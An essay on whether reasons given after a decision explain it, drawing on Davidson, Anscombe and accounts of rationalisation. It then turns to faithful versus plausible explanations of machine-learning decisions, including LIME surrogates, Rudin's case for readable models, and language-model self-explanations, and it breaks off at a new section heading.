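# Whether reasons given after a decision can explain it, in people and in machines

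## What an explanation of a decision is

A manager interviews a man for a job in her accounts department and turns him down. The next day a colleague asks her why, and she says he had too little experience of managing budgets. Her answer is a post hoc account, which is a statement, made after a decision, of why somebody made that decision. The statement may be true or false. People give such accounts every day, employers and courts rely on them, and AI systems now produce them on request. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how often these accounts give the real reasons for a decision, and researchers now study the same question in language models.

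The colleague's "why" runs four questions together:

- What caused the decision? Perhaps the applicant's creased shirt put the manager off, and in a pressed one he would have got the job.
- What did she take as her reason? She may have thought about budgets all through the interview and never about the shirt.
- What would justify turning him down? If the post involves no budgets, her answer does not.
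- What would satisfy the person asking? The colleague may only want to know whether to send her more candidates like this one, while the applicant wants to know what to change before his next interview.

One sentence often answers all four questions. When it does not, the listener can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

Whether the listener can understand an explanation may be part of what makes it one. Raz (2007), in *Reasons*, suggested that a good explanation must be one that the people it is addressed to could understand, given who they are and how much effort anyone could reasonably expect of them. By this standard, a complete record of the manager's brain activity would be useless to her colleague. The standard also requires that the explanation explain what it sets out to explain, which a listener's satisfaction doesn't prove.

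### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reason for a decision. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is a consideration on which the agent based the decision. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the agent made the decision, including facts the agent never considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the first two with a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it and may also be what motivated her. A corrupt minister could introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would count in favour of the tax just as much, but would have nothing to do with why she introduced it.

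In a simple case, a single fact fills all three roles. The post requires a licence, and the manager notices that the applicant has none and rejects him for that reason. But small changes to the story can mean that the same fact no longer fills all three roles.

Suppose the applicant had forged a reference and nobody found out until the following month. The forgery was a reason not to hire him on Monday, but it played no part in the decision. (Some philosophers would object that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if she knows it or is in a position to know it. Their stock example, from Judith Thomson, is someone who flips a light switch at home and, by a coincidence nobody could have foreseen, burns a neighbour.) Either way, a manager who cites the forgery a month later is offering a justification that cannot explain the decision.

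Or suppose she had mixed him up with another candidate, whom a previous employer had sacked for theft. She rejected him over a theft he never committed. No fact about a theft favoured rejecting him or can explain why she did. Her belief that he had stolen explains it. The encyclopedia entry makes the same distinction with Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. His motivating reason is the supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is that he believed in it. Philosophers disagree about whether a false consideration should be called a "reason" at all, and some prefer "apparent reason".

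The creased shirt is the hardest case. It explains the manager's decision, but she never weighed it, so it was not her motivating reason. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, borrows a similar case from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in which a teacher gives a student a better grade than she deserves because her neat dress has swayed him without his noticing. Dancy preferred to call the dress a cause, not a reason. Gascón follows Maria Alvarez, who replies that one fact can be both, because we use "cause" to talk about what happens in nature and "reason" to talk about what we cite when we explain. In this usage, explanatory reasons don't require an agent, so rain, a building's collapse and a computer program's output can have them too.

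A normative reason can be real and still be outweighed. Thin budget experience may count against an applicant, but his ten years of excellent work may count more heavily in his favor. The manager might therefore cite a true and relevant consideration that did move her without having justified the decision. She may also have noticed two points against him, his thin budget experience and the salary he asked for, and acted on only one of them. In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which shaped the modern debate, the American philosopher Donald Davidson based his argument that reasons are causes on that possibility.

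### Two meanings of "rationalisation"

In everyday use, the word "rationalisation" is a criticism. Gascón quotes Robert Audi's definition of a rationalisation as an account of one's own action that gives one or more reasons for it and represents it as rational, at least on the face of it, given those reasons, but does not explain why one did it. Gascón's example is a man who says he avoids peppers for his health when he simply dislikes them.

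Other writers agree that rationalisation is faulty but identify different faults. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a biased search. A factor such as self-interest, which has little bearing on whether a conclusion is true, inclines a person towards the conclusion and then distorts how she looks for and assesses arguments for it. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, describes a kind of make-believe in which a person acts as if truth were guiding her deliberation, though the evidence only partly constrains her. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, gives the simplest account, in which a person acts and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational.

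These definitions give different results when an invented reason happens to be the real one. If the manager makes up the point about budgets on Tuesday, and budgets happen to be what moved her on Monday, she has not rationalised by Audi's definition, because his third condition fails, but she has by a definition based on origin, such as Cushman's. Defining the word by origin has the practical advantage that one can ask where somebody's reasons came from before anyone has established what caused the decision. A rationalisation in the critical sense is then an account, given after a decision, that supplies reasons which would have made the decision sensible but does not draw them from the process that produced it.

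Davidson used the word "rationalise" without implying criticism. For him, to rationalise an action is to explain it by giving the agent's reason. O'Brien (2006), in *Davidson on Justification and Rationalization*, quotes his condition that the reason must let us see "something the agent saw, or thought he saw, in his action". The reason need not be a good one. O'Brien describes a person who opens a window to cool a room, not knowing that it is hotter outside. Once we learn of her mistake, we understand why she opened the window. Her reason rationalises the act even though the facts do not justify it.

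Calling the manager's answer a rationalisation can therefore be praise or blame, since it can mean that the answer explains the decision through her reason, as in Davidson's sense, or that it does not explain the decision, as in Audi's. A reader confused by the word asked Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) how a rationalisation could ever be reasonable. In their sense it never can, by definition, and they pointed to Davidson as someone who used the word without implying criticism. They also agreed that it can be reasonable to look for grounds after making an intuitive judgement, if the judgement was warranted to begin with.

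### Lies, confabulations and honest reconstructions

The answers the manager might give on Tuesday differ in whether she believes them and in whether they rest on evidence about how she came to decide.

| Her answer | Does she believe it? | Does it rest on evidence about how she decided? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | No, though she may have such evidence and speak against it |
| Confabulation | Yes | No, and she is unaware of this |
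| Rationalisation (critical sense) | Yes or no | No |
| Honest reconstruction | Yes | Yes |

People confabulate when they give an ill-grounded account of their own conduct without knowing that it is ill-grounded. They are not lying, because they believe what they say. Gascón describes a student who says she chose philosophy for love of knowledge when she was actually drawn by the prospect of high cultural status. If she knows this, she is insincere. If she doesn't, Gascón thinks many of us would still see her as falling short of rationality, but nobody could call her a liar. People can also lie about their motives by making true statements about the merits of their choice. Gascón imagines voting for a candidate because she comes from his home town, then defending the vote by citing her real honesty and competence. He would mislead by suggesting that those qualities were why he voted for her.

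Definitions of rationalisation differ on whether the speaker must believe the justification she gives. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *A Theory of Rationalization*, requires that she come to accept it as the rational ground of her belief, which excludes someone who offers a justification she doesn't accept. Audi's definition does not require this. A rationalisation that the speaker believes will usually also be a confabulation, but some confabulations are not rationalisations. For example, a manager who says "I must have been tired", with no grounds for thinking so, has not made the decision look sensible.

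The evidence test is harder to apply because people do not normally consult evidence about their own reasons. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, quotes Davidson's remark that, although a person can be wrong about her reasons, "you usually have no evidence and make no observations". If she knows them by introspection, which observers cannot share, it would be a mistake to demand evidence that others could check. The test has to count memory and introspection as evidence when they do give her access to how she decided. How often they do is disputed, and in some psychology experiments people sincerely give the wrong reasons.

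Some cases fall in between. Gascón mentions someone who buys a bottle of water and says he was thirsty. The buyer is surely right, but perhaps only because he knows, as everyone does, why people buy water. A bystander would have said the same, so the example doesn't show privileged access, the ability to report on oneself better than an equally informed observer can.

Neither test shows whether an account is true, since an honest reconstruction from good notes can be wrong and a confabulation can be right by luck. "Post hoc" describes only when an account was given, not whether it is accurate. If the manager wrote down her thoughts during the interview and reads them out the next day, her account is post hoc but may be accurate, as may an air-crash report. An account written before the decision is announced can also be inaccurate. A manager who has already made up her mind can draft her reasons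 before announcing the decision, and they may have as little to do with it as any she invents later.

### The same questions about a machine

The firm might instead use a language model, a program that continues text, to screen applicants. The model consists largely of a huge collection of numbers. Training fixed these in advance by adjusting them a little at a time until the model's output scored well against examples and ratings. To give a verdict, the model converts the application into numbers, combines these with its stored ones through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, eventually producing the verdict "Reject".

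A chain of thought is one of two sorts of text that may accompany the verdict and look like reasons for it. It is the intermediate text the model writes before its answer, for instance a few paragraphs about the applicant's experience. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can change the verdict. It can also make no difference, if the calculation favoured "reject" so strongly from the start that almost any intermediate text would have led there. In that case the decision was, in effect, already made before the chain of thought was written.

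A self-explanation is a model's account of its own output, given when asked and usually after the model has answered. When the firm types "why?" beneath the verdict, the model runs the same kind of calculation on the longer text. That calculation can draw on the application, the verdict, and what the model learned in training from the many people who have written about why they turned someone down. Only experiments can show whether it also draws on how the model reached this particular verdict.

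Some of this vocabulary applies easily to models. A model's verdict certainly has explanatory reasons, and they are in one respect easier to find than the manager's. Anyone with the program can change the home address on the application and see whether "reject" becomes "accept", but nobody can rerun Monday's interview with a pressed shirt. It is unclear whether the verdict also has motivating reasons, because a model may not decide in light of any consideration. The difference between a lie and a confabulation depends on what the speaker believes, and it is no clearer what, if anything, a model believes.

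Researchers use two terms that avoid these disputes. An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what determined the output, and plausible if it convinces its audience. Both terms apply unchanged to the manager's explanations. If the home address decided the verdict, "He lacks budget experience" is plausible but unfaithful. "He lives in the wrong district" is faithful, but few recruiters would accept it as a reason. A full printout of the arithmetic would also be faithful, but no recruiter could follow it. Plausibility is much easier to check than faithfulness because it depends only on the audience, which also makes it weak evidence of faithfulness.

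### Four views

There are four competing views of what counts as explaining a decision. Davidson holds that an explanation must name what caused the decision, so the manager's answer fails if budgets played no part in it. On a second view, reasons make sense of a decision without reporting its causes, so the manager explains hers by showing why rejecting the man looked sensible to her. According to a separate entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal view remains dominant. A third view starts from Cushman's observation that people often adjust their beliefs and desires to match the ones they invented when rationalising. A rationalisation can therefore become true once someone adopts it, at least of the manager's later decisions. On the fourth view, reasons given afterwards justify a decision rather than explain it, so her colleague should ask whether the reasons are good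 and worry less about whether they were hers on Monday. The views differ on whether giving one's reason is a claim about causes, whether an account can change the facts it describes, and whether people who ask for reasons want an explanation at all.

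## The view that an explanation must name what produced the decision

Suppose the applicant's little budget experience and the salary he asked for were both good grounds for turning him down, but only the salary moved the manager. If she tells her colleague the next day that he had little budget experience, she gives a true reason that justifies her decision but doesn't explain why she made it. On Davidson's view, a reason explains a decision only if it helped produce it.

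In 1963, it was not obvious to most philosophers of action that an explanation must name what produced the decision. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, reports that many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. In their view, even someone who says that a man knelt because he had decided to propose is not citing the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's paper was largely responsible for overturning this consensus.

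### Davidson's argument

*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints the 1963 paper beside later ones that correct parts of it. The argument starts from the claim that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair her primary reason. The attitude, which he called a "pro attitude", can be a desire, a moral principle, a social convention or a passing urge, and she need not think the action worth doing. His example is a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. People normally mention only half of the pair. When the manager says "he'd never managed a budget", she leaves out her wish to appoint someone who has, because her colleague can work it out.

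A primary reason is always a reason for an action under some description. Davidson imagines flipping a switch, which turns on the light and, without his knowing it, warns a prowler that he is home. This is one action with several descriptions. Wanting light is his reason for flipping the switch but not for warning the prowler. Similarly, if the applicant was the only candidate over fifty, the manager can have a reason for rejecting him that is not a reason for rejecting the only candidate over fifty.

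From there the argument is short:

1. A primary reason shows that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for the action. In this thin sense, every explanation that gives the agent's reason also justifies what she did.
2. But an agent can have a primary reason for an action, and perform the action, and still not perform it for that reason.
3. So the fit between a reason and an action cannot be what makes it the reason she acted on. The manager's two points fit the rejection equally well.
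4. We mark the difference with the word "because". She rejected him because of the salary. A causal link would account for this "because", and Davidson knew of no satisfactory alternative.
5. The primary reason for an action is therefore its cause.

Step 4 is a challenge to opponents, not a proof. As Speaks reads the paper, Davidson's main argument for the causal claim is that there is no real alternative, so an opponent could answer him by finding another way to tell the two cases apart.

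Much of the paper deals with arguments by Davidson's contemporaries that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden had held that we explain why a driver raised his arm by redescribing it as signalling, which places it among rules and purposes, and that this explanation is not causal. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action. But we also redescribe events by their causes, as when a doctor calls an injury a burn. And a driver who knows he ought to signal might raise his arm for some other reason, so those rules and purposes do not settle why he raised it.

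Other critics said that causes require laws, and there is no law that managers reject applicants with thin experience. Davidson replied that we are often sure of a cause without knowing the law that covers it. He could be certain that a rock had broken a window without knowing how to predict which blows break which windows. Some law must exist, he thought, but it need not use the words we use to describe the events. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law connecting them need not refer to newspaper pages. Similarly, the laws behind a decision may be neurological or physical and not refer to reasons.

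Self-knowledge was a harder problem for Davidson. He held that people usually know their own reasons without evidence, but normally need evidence to know what caused what. He denied that these claims conflict, and thought people could be wrong about their reasons, particularly when they have two and like only one of them. A man who is poisoning Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which of these moved him. Speaks objects that this does nothing to explain how anyone could know such a cause without evidence. The causal view does not settle how often people are right about their reasons, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson later argued from experiments that they are often wrong.

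On this view, a rationalisation does not explain a decision at all if the reason it cites played no part in it, however good the reason or sincere the speaker. An account that gives only some of the reasons can still explain part of the decision. Davidson remarked that what we later call *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time. If the salary and the budgets both influenced the manager's decision, she partly explains it by citing the budgets, but she misleads her colleague if she lets him think nothing else counted.

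### The right cause working in the wrong way

Naming a cause is not enough. In a 1973 paper, Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would rationalise letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Brewer locates the fault in how the desire and belief cause the climber to let go: they give him a reason to do it, but the fact that they do so is causally irrelevant to what happens. The same could happen in an office if the manager were so flustered by wanting to reject the man that her pen slipped into the "reject" box before she had made up her mind.

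A causal chain can also go astray after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The philosopher David Armstrong answered that an intended result must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would, and the gunman had expected the bullet to kill. Davidson was not sure that this resolved the case of the pigs, but he was sure that it did not resolve the case of the climber, where the chain goes astray in the climber's own mind. He wrote that he despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it.

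Others have kept trying, and one proposal that Speaks describes concerns basic actions, which a person performs without doing anything else first, such as loosening a grip. It requires the person's attitudes to keep guiding such an action while it happens, and the climber's attitudes do not guide his hand. Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, requires a belief or desire to cause the movement because of its content, or what it is about. The climber's case fails this condition. His thought may unnerve him because of what it is about, but his nervousness then moves his hand, and that nervousness does not have the content of an intention to let go. Normal actions also involve events without content, such as nerve signals, but Schlosser answers that these belong to a lower level of explanation and that his condition applies only to the states we mention in everyday psychology.

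McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, argues that three well-known examples all break a rule about causation in general, the philosopher Stephen Yablo's requirement that a cause be proportional to its effect. Roughly, the cause should include what was needed to produce the effect and nothing more. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, thinks Davidson was right to give up on specifying the correct route.

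I would be a mistake to take comfort from this on behalf of rationalisations.

The climber example shows that a reason can cause an action without being the agent's reason for it, so causing the action is not sufficient. In 1963 Davidson claimed only that it is necessary. An explanation that names something that played no part in causing the action fails that condition, however the right kind of causal route is described.

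### How LIME builds a surrogate

Someone who holds this view about people will want an account of a machine's decision to name what produced the output. Since nobody can follow a large model's full arithmetic, one remedy is a surrogate, a second and much simpler model that imitates the first and that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method for building one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME imitates the original model only in the neighbourhood of a single decision, and it needs no access to the model's insides. To explain a verdict on one application, it goes through these steps:

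1. Describe the application by features that a person can understand, each of them present or absent, even if the model itself works with others.
2. Make many altered copies of the application by switching features at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on the nearest copies count most.
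6. Show the user the features and their weights.

In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model, G is the set of simple models under consideration, and πₓ measures nearness to x. L measures how badly a simple model g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance by counting the features it uses. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g for which the total is smallest. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues define L as

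L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies, where z is a copy in the form the model takes as input and z′ is the same copy described in readable features.

Looking for what produced a decision can uncover causes that nobody would have guessed. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program classified 94 per cent of unseen messages correctly, but for one message, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, 99 per cent of the messages containing "Posting" belonged to the atheism group, and the program had learned this pattern. A person inventing a plausible reason for the classification would have cited words about God.

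### A loan that depends on two conditions

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income *and* a clean repayment record, and otherwise refuses. Asha has both and gets her loan. Two features allow only four kinds of applicant, so LIME can try them all. In this example, each change from Asha's application halves the applicant's weight.

| Steady income | Clean record | Program's output | Weight | Surrogate's output |
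|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 (approve) | 1 | 0.89 |
| Yes | No | 0 (refuse) | 1/2 | 0.22 |
| No | Yes | 0 (refuse) | 1/2 | 0.22 |
| No | No | 0 (refuse) | 1/4 | −0.44 |

The weighted sum that fits best is

g = −0.44 + 0.67 × (steady income) + 0.67 × (clean record)

Asha learns that each feature contributed 0.67. Both features mattered, and if we count any surrogate output above 0.5 as an approval, the surrogate's decisions match the program's for all four applicants. But in the program, neither feature helps without the other, and a reader who sees two separate contributions will naturally assume that either would have helped alone.

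This matters more for Ben, who has neither and is refused. LIME now weights the copies by their nearness to his application, and the best fit gives each feature a weight of 0.33. Ben concludes that a steady income would get him part of the way to approval. He finds a steady job, applies again and gets the same output, 0. He also can't tell from his weights what kind of rule the bank has. At a bank where *either* condition was enough, an approved applicant with both would also get weights of 0.33 and 0.33.

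Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the decision, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it, and they suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. That would help in the loan example, where the surrogate accounts for 80 per cent of the weighted variation in the program's output around Asha but only 50 per cent around Ben.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

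Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that the problem is general and that "explanations must be wrong." A surrogate that matched the original model everywhere would be the original, and nobody would need both. Any simpler surrogate must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a judge who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust it in the case before her.

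That argument goes slightly too far, since a judge who knew where the surrogate failed could still rely on it elsewhere. Rudin has another argument that does not depend on how often the two models disagree. American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model that imitated COMPAS using race, among other things, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a tool that used only those two factors could have a close imitation that used race. Anyone who relied on the imitation to explain a black man's high score would then wrongly attribute it to his race. The company keeps its formula secret, so Rudin says only that this may be what happened. A tool that never uses race can still treat black defendants worse, but that is a different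 accusation. As in the manager's case, the reason given would fit the result but play no part in producing it, and even perfect agreement between the two models would not reveal this.

Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" and, for high-stakes decisions, using models simple enough to read. With such a model, Ben's bank could just print its rule. She reports that readable models are usually only slightly less accurate, if at all, when the data come as tables of meaningful features, although people often assume the difference is larger. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those inputs, over half of the forms will contain an error.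 She concedes that it is hard for companies to make money from such simple models.

Her evidence is strongest for tabular data. She thinks image models can have some forms of interpretability too, but nobody has replaced a large language model with a short list of rules. A model's reputation for being readable is also weak evidence that it is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers once regarded attention, a component of language models that weights the input words, as inherently interpretable, and that later work cast doubt on whether those weights are faithful.

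### When a simplification becomes a falsehood

Defenders of surrogates can reply that every explanation leaves things out. An air-crash report omits most of the physics, and nobody calls it false for that. Páez (2019) goes further in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arguing that explanations in the traditional sense have to be true, that explanations of most opaque models cannot meet this condition, and that researchers should therefore aim at understanding, which is compatible with some falsehood. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of "felicitous falsehoods", the idealisations scientists use to make sense of the world.

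Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, also do not require an explanation to be strictly true, but they do require it to approximate the truth, be relevant to the question, and let the listener act in a more informed way. They add in a footnote that people are good at constructing post hoc rationalisations, which we do not generally count as adequate explanations. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, hold that an explanation succeeds if the picture it gives the listener of the system remains consistent with further observations. They regard faithfulness as useful for this but not necessary, though they also hold that an explanation should not misdescribe the history of the event.

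The defenders are right that an explanation can be incomplete without being faulty, but omitting a cause is different from citing something that was not one. A rough test is whether the decision would have changed if the cited fact had been different. If the bank tells Asha that she got her loan because of her clean record, the explanation leaves out her income but is still true, because the bank would have refused her without the clean record. If it tells Ben that a steady income would have helped, that is false, because a steady income would have made no difference. Similarly, if COMPAS does not use race, changing the race on a defendant's file would not change his score.

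Ben's account also fails by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, because his second refusal contradicts the picture he had formed. But he finds this out only by applying again, and many people get a single decision. The test can also miss the actual cause. If the manager would have rejected the applicant over budgets anyway, a lower salary demand would not have changed the decision, even though the salary was her reason for it.

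### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg accept Rudin's premise but draw a different conclusion. An interpretation approximates the model and so loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They therefore consider it unproductive to keep showing that methods are not perfectly faithful, and ask researchers to work out when a method is faithful *enough* to be useful. They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, since a method might work for film reviews and fail for question answering. They also suggest grading it by region of the input space, since a method might be reliable for some cases and not others. LIME, for example, fits the model better around Asha than around Ben. They leave the exact measures for others to define.

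Jacovi and Goldberg firmly reject two ways of grading whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Checking whether users make better decisions does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

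Researchers often measure fidelity instead, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this practice to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The assumption fails in Rudin's example of race. Erasure tests come closer to identifying causes, because the experimenter deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes.

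Recent work has raised fidelity scores considerably. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a nonlinear one and reported lower and less variable error than LIME on two datasets and three kinds of model, though the paper was testing its own method. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models that it could only query. The surrogates' log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the outcome) differed from the models' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for a human analyst's surrogates. The error was largest for neural networks, averaging 0.269, or a factor of about 1.3 in the odds. Although these surrogates imitate the models well, a high fidelity score still does not show whether a surrogate uses the model's own features or close correlates of them.

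*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) also identifies a mathematical limit. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of functions the model might be computing. By this definition, many popular methods are uninformative about complex models. For example, SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the input features, does not narrow down the possibilities if the model could be any decision tree. The paper also derives conditions under which such methods become informative. This supports grading methods by the kind of model they are applied to, and counts against the hope of a method that explains everything.

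Language models can also write explanations themselves, without any surrogate. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares what models did with how they explained it in two technical tasks. When the models chose settings for a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, they often succeeded but misidentified why their choice worked. When they tuned the training of another model, they often diagnosed the problem correctly and failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both tasks. Chacón Sartori concludes that we should also require a "basing relation" that links the explanation to the action, which is close to what Davidson required of "because". The experiments cover only two tasks, and they test whether a model knows why its choice worked, not why it made the choice. To test the latter, experimenters have to change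 the input and see whether the choice and the stated reasons change together, which is the method used in tests of chains of thought.

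## The view that reasons make sense of a decision without reporting its causes

Some philosophers think the causal view misunderstands what the manager's colleague is asking for. In their view, he wants to see the point of turning the man down, which she can explain without reporting what went on in her head beforehand. But they must still answer Davidson's question of how, if causes don't matter, the reason she acted on differs from a reason she merely had.

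### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The classic statement of this view is *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She defined an intentional action as one to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three senses of the question. If someone says the cafeteria is serving chips and we ask why, "that's what the sign said" gives evidence. If the lights go out, "we blew a fuse" gives a cause. If a man walks out of a lecture, "he needed more coffee" gives his reason, which is the sense Anscombe meant.

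Defining this sense of "why?" as the one that asks for reasons would be circular, so Anscombe identified it by the replies that show the question does not apply. One is "I didn't know I was doing that". In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh imagines someone who sprays a lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. He can say why he is spraying the lawn, but he is merely surprised if asked why he is spraying grass killer on it. The question also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk a body sometimes gives as a person falls asleep, or when the answer only names a cause. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" tells us what produced the movement but shows no point in it. Someone who answers "No particular reason", however, accepts that the question applies. Anscombe compared this to answering "none" when asked how much money you have in your pocket.

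She called the startle a mental cause and denied that motives are causes. A motive can concern something past, as revenge does, or a future goal, or it can put the action in a certain light, as when we say that he did it out of friendship. The manager's reason, "he'd never managed a budget", concerns the goal of an accounts department that works. The creased shirt is at most a mental cause. On this view, citing the shirt doesn't compete with giving the manager's reason, because the two answer different questions.

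On this view, a person can decide for a reason without having deliberated. Anscombe's best-known example is a man who moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills it to poison the people inside. We can set out his reasons as a chain from the goal to the movement of his arm, but Anscombe insisted that the chain describes an order in what he is doing, not what goes on in his mind. So a manager who rejected an applicant without a conscious thought may still have done it for the reason she gives. Davidson didn't require conscious deliberation either, but he did require the reason to have caused the action.

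### Knowing without observing

Anscombe held that people know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. Her model is someone who shops from a list. If a detective follows the shopper and writes down what goes into the basket, the two lists may look the same. In *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, Thompson (1998) explains that if a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. An agent's knowledge of her own action is like the shopper's list because it shapes the action and doesn't just record it.

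Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, draws an answer to Davidson from this. The reason for which the manager acts is the one that figures in her knowledge of what she is doing, and a reason she merely has does not. This also accounts for something Davidson found difficult, which is that people usually know their reasons without evidence. And it gives Anscombe a reply to the case of the climber whose grip loosens from nerves. In a later paper, which Singh quotes, she argued that whatever causal link one found between a desire and an act, one could still ask whether the person did it for the sake of the goal. On her account the reason is part of the action's structure, so no link between the two can go astray. (Singh notes that Sarah Paul has argued that a similar problem arises for her opponents' rivals too.)

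Singh concludes that for Anscombe a sincere agent cannot be mistaken about the reason she acted on. If a man says "I don't know why I did it", Anscombe denied that there could be "a reason, if only he knew it", even if psychoanalysis later persuades him to accept one. This is hard to believe in Kietzmann's example, where Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble. He thinks he is doing it to help her, but in fact he wants to look generous and can't admit it to himself. The manager's case raises a simpler difficulty. Even if she could not have been wrong on Monday about what she was doing, she may misremember it when she answers on Tuesday.

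The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose later work Kietzmann discusses, accepted that other people can sometimes correct the agent. He thought an explanation should fit the agent's own understanding of the action, as well as her character, her opinions and the rest of her life. Usually the agent's understanding agrees with the rest, and the easiest way to find out why someone did something is to ask them. When they conflict, as with Adrian, an outsider who knows the agent well may have the better explanation. But von Wright thought there was no further fact behind the best interpretation, and said, admitting that he exaggerated, that such an explanation is neither true nor false.

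Kietzmann adds that Davidson's own account of how we interpret people relies on the same kind of fit and doesn't involve checking for a cause. That seems right about the method, but something besides the fit could still help make an interpretation correct. Speaks raises a similar objection to an argument in *Intention*, pointing out that we learn about electrons from the blips they cause on an instrument, but electrons don't depend on blips.

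### What she would have done instead

The American philosopher Scott Sehon offers a test that relies less on the agent's word. He takes the phrase "in order to" as basic and denies that we can reduce it to talk of causes. In a review of Sehon's 2005 book *Teleological Realism*, Walden gives the example of Telemachus, who travels to Sparta in order to find his father, Odysseus, because Menelaus lives there and may know where Odysseus is. Explanations that give the goal of an action are called teleological.

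Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of a later book, lists what Sehon would check. The behaviour should be a suitable way to reach the goal, given the agent's circumstances and what she believes. The goal should be of value to her. And both facts should support claims about what she would have done in other circumstances:

If she did B in order to achieve G, then, other things equal, had G required C instead, she would have done C.

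Telemachus went to Sparta to see Menelaus, so if Menelaus had lived in Corinth, he would have gone there instead. Suppose a manager says she turned down a job candidate to keep the salary bill low, and her colleague points out that the only other candidate wants a higher salary. If she hires the other candidate anyway, saving money was probably not her goal. Anscombe made the related point that someone who claims to be doing one thing in order to bring about another cannot also accept that the first won't bring about the second.

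### Dennett's real patterns

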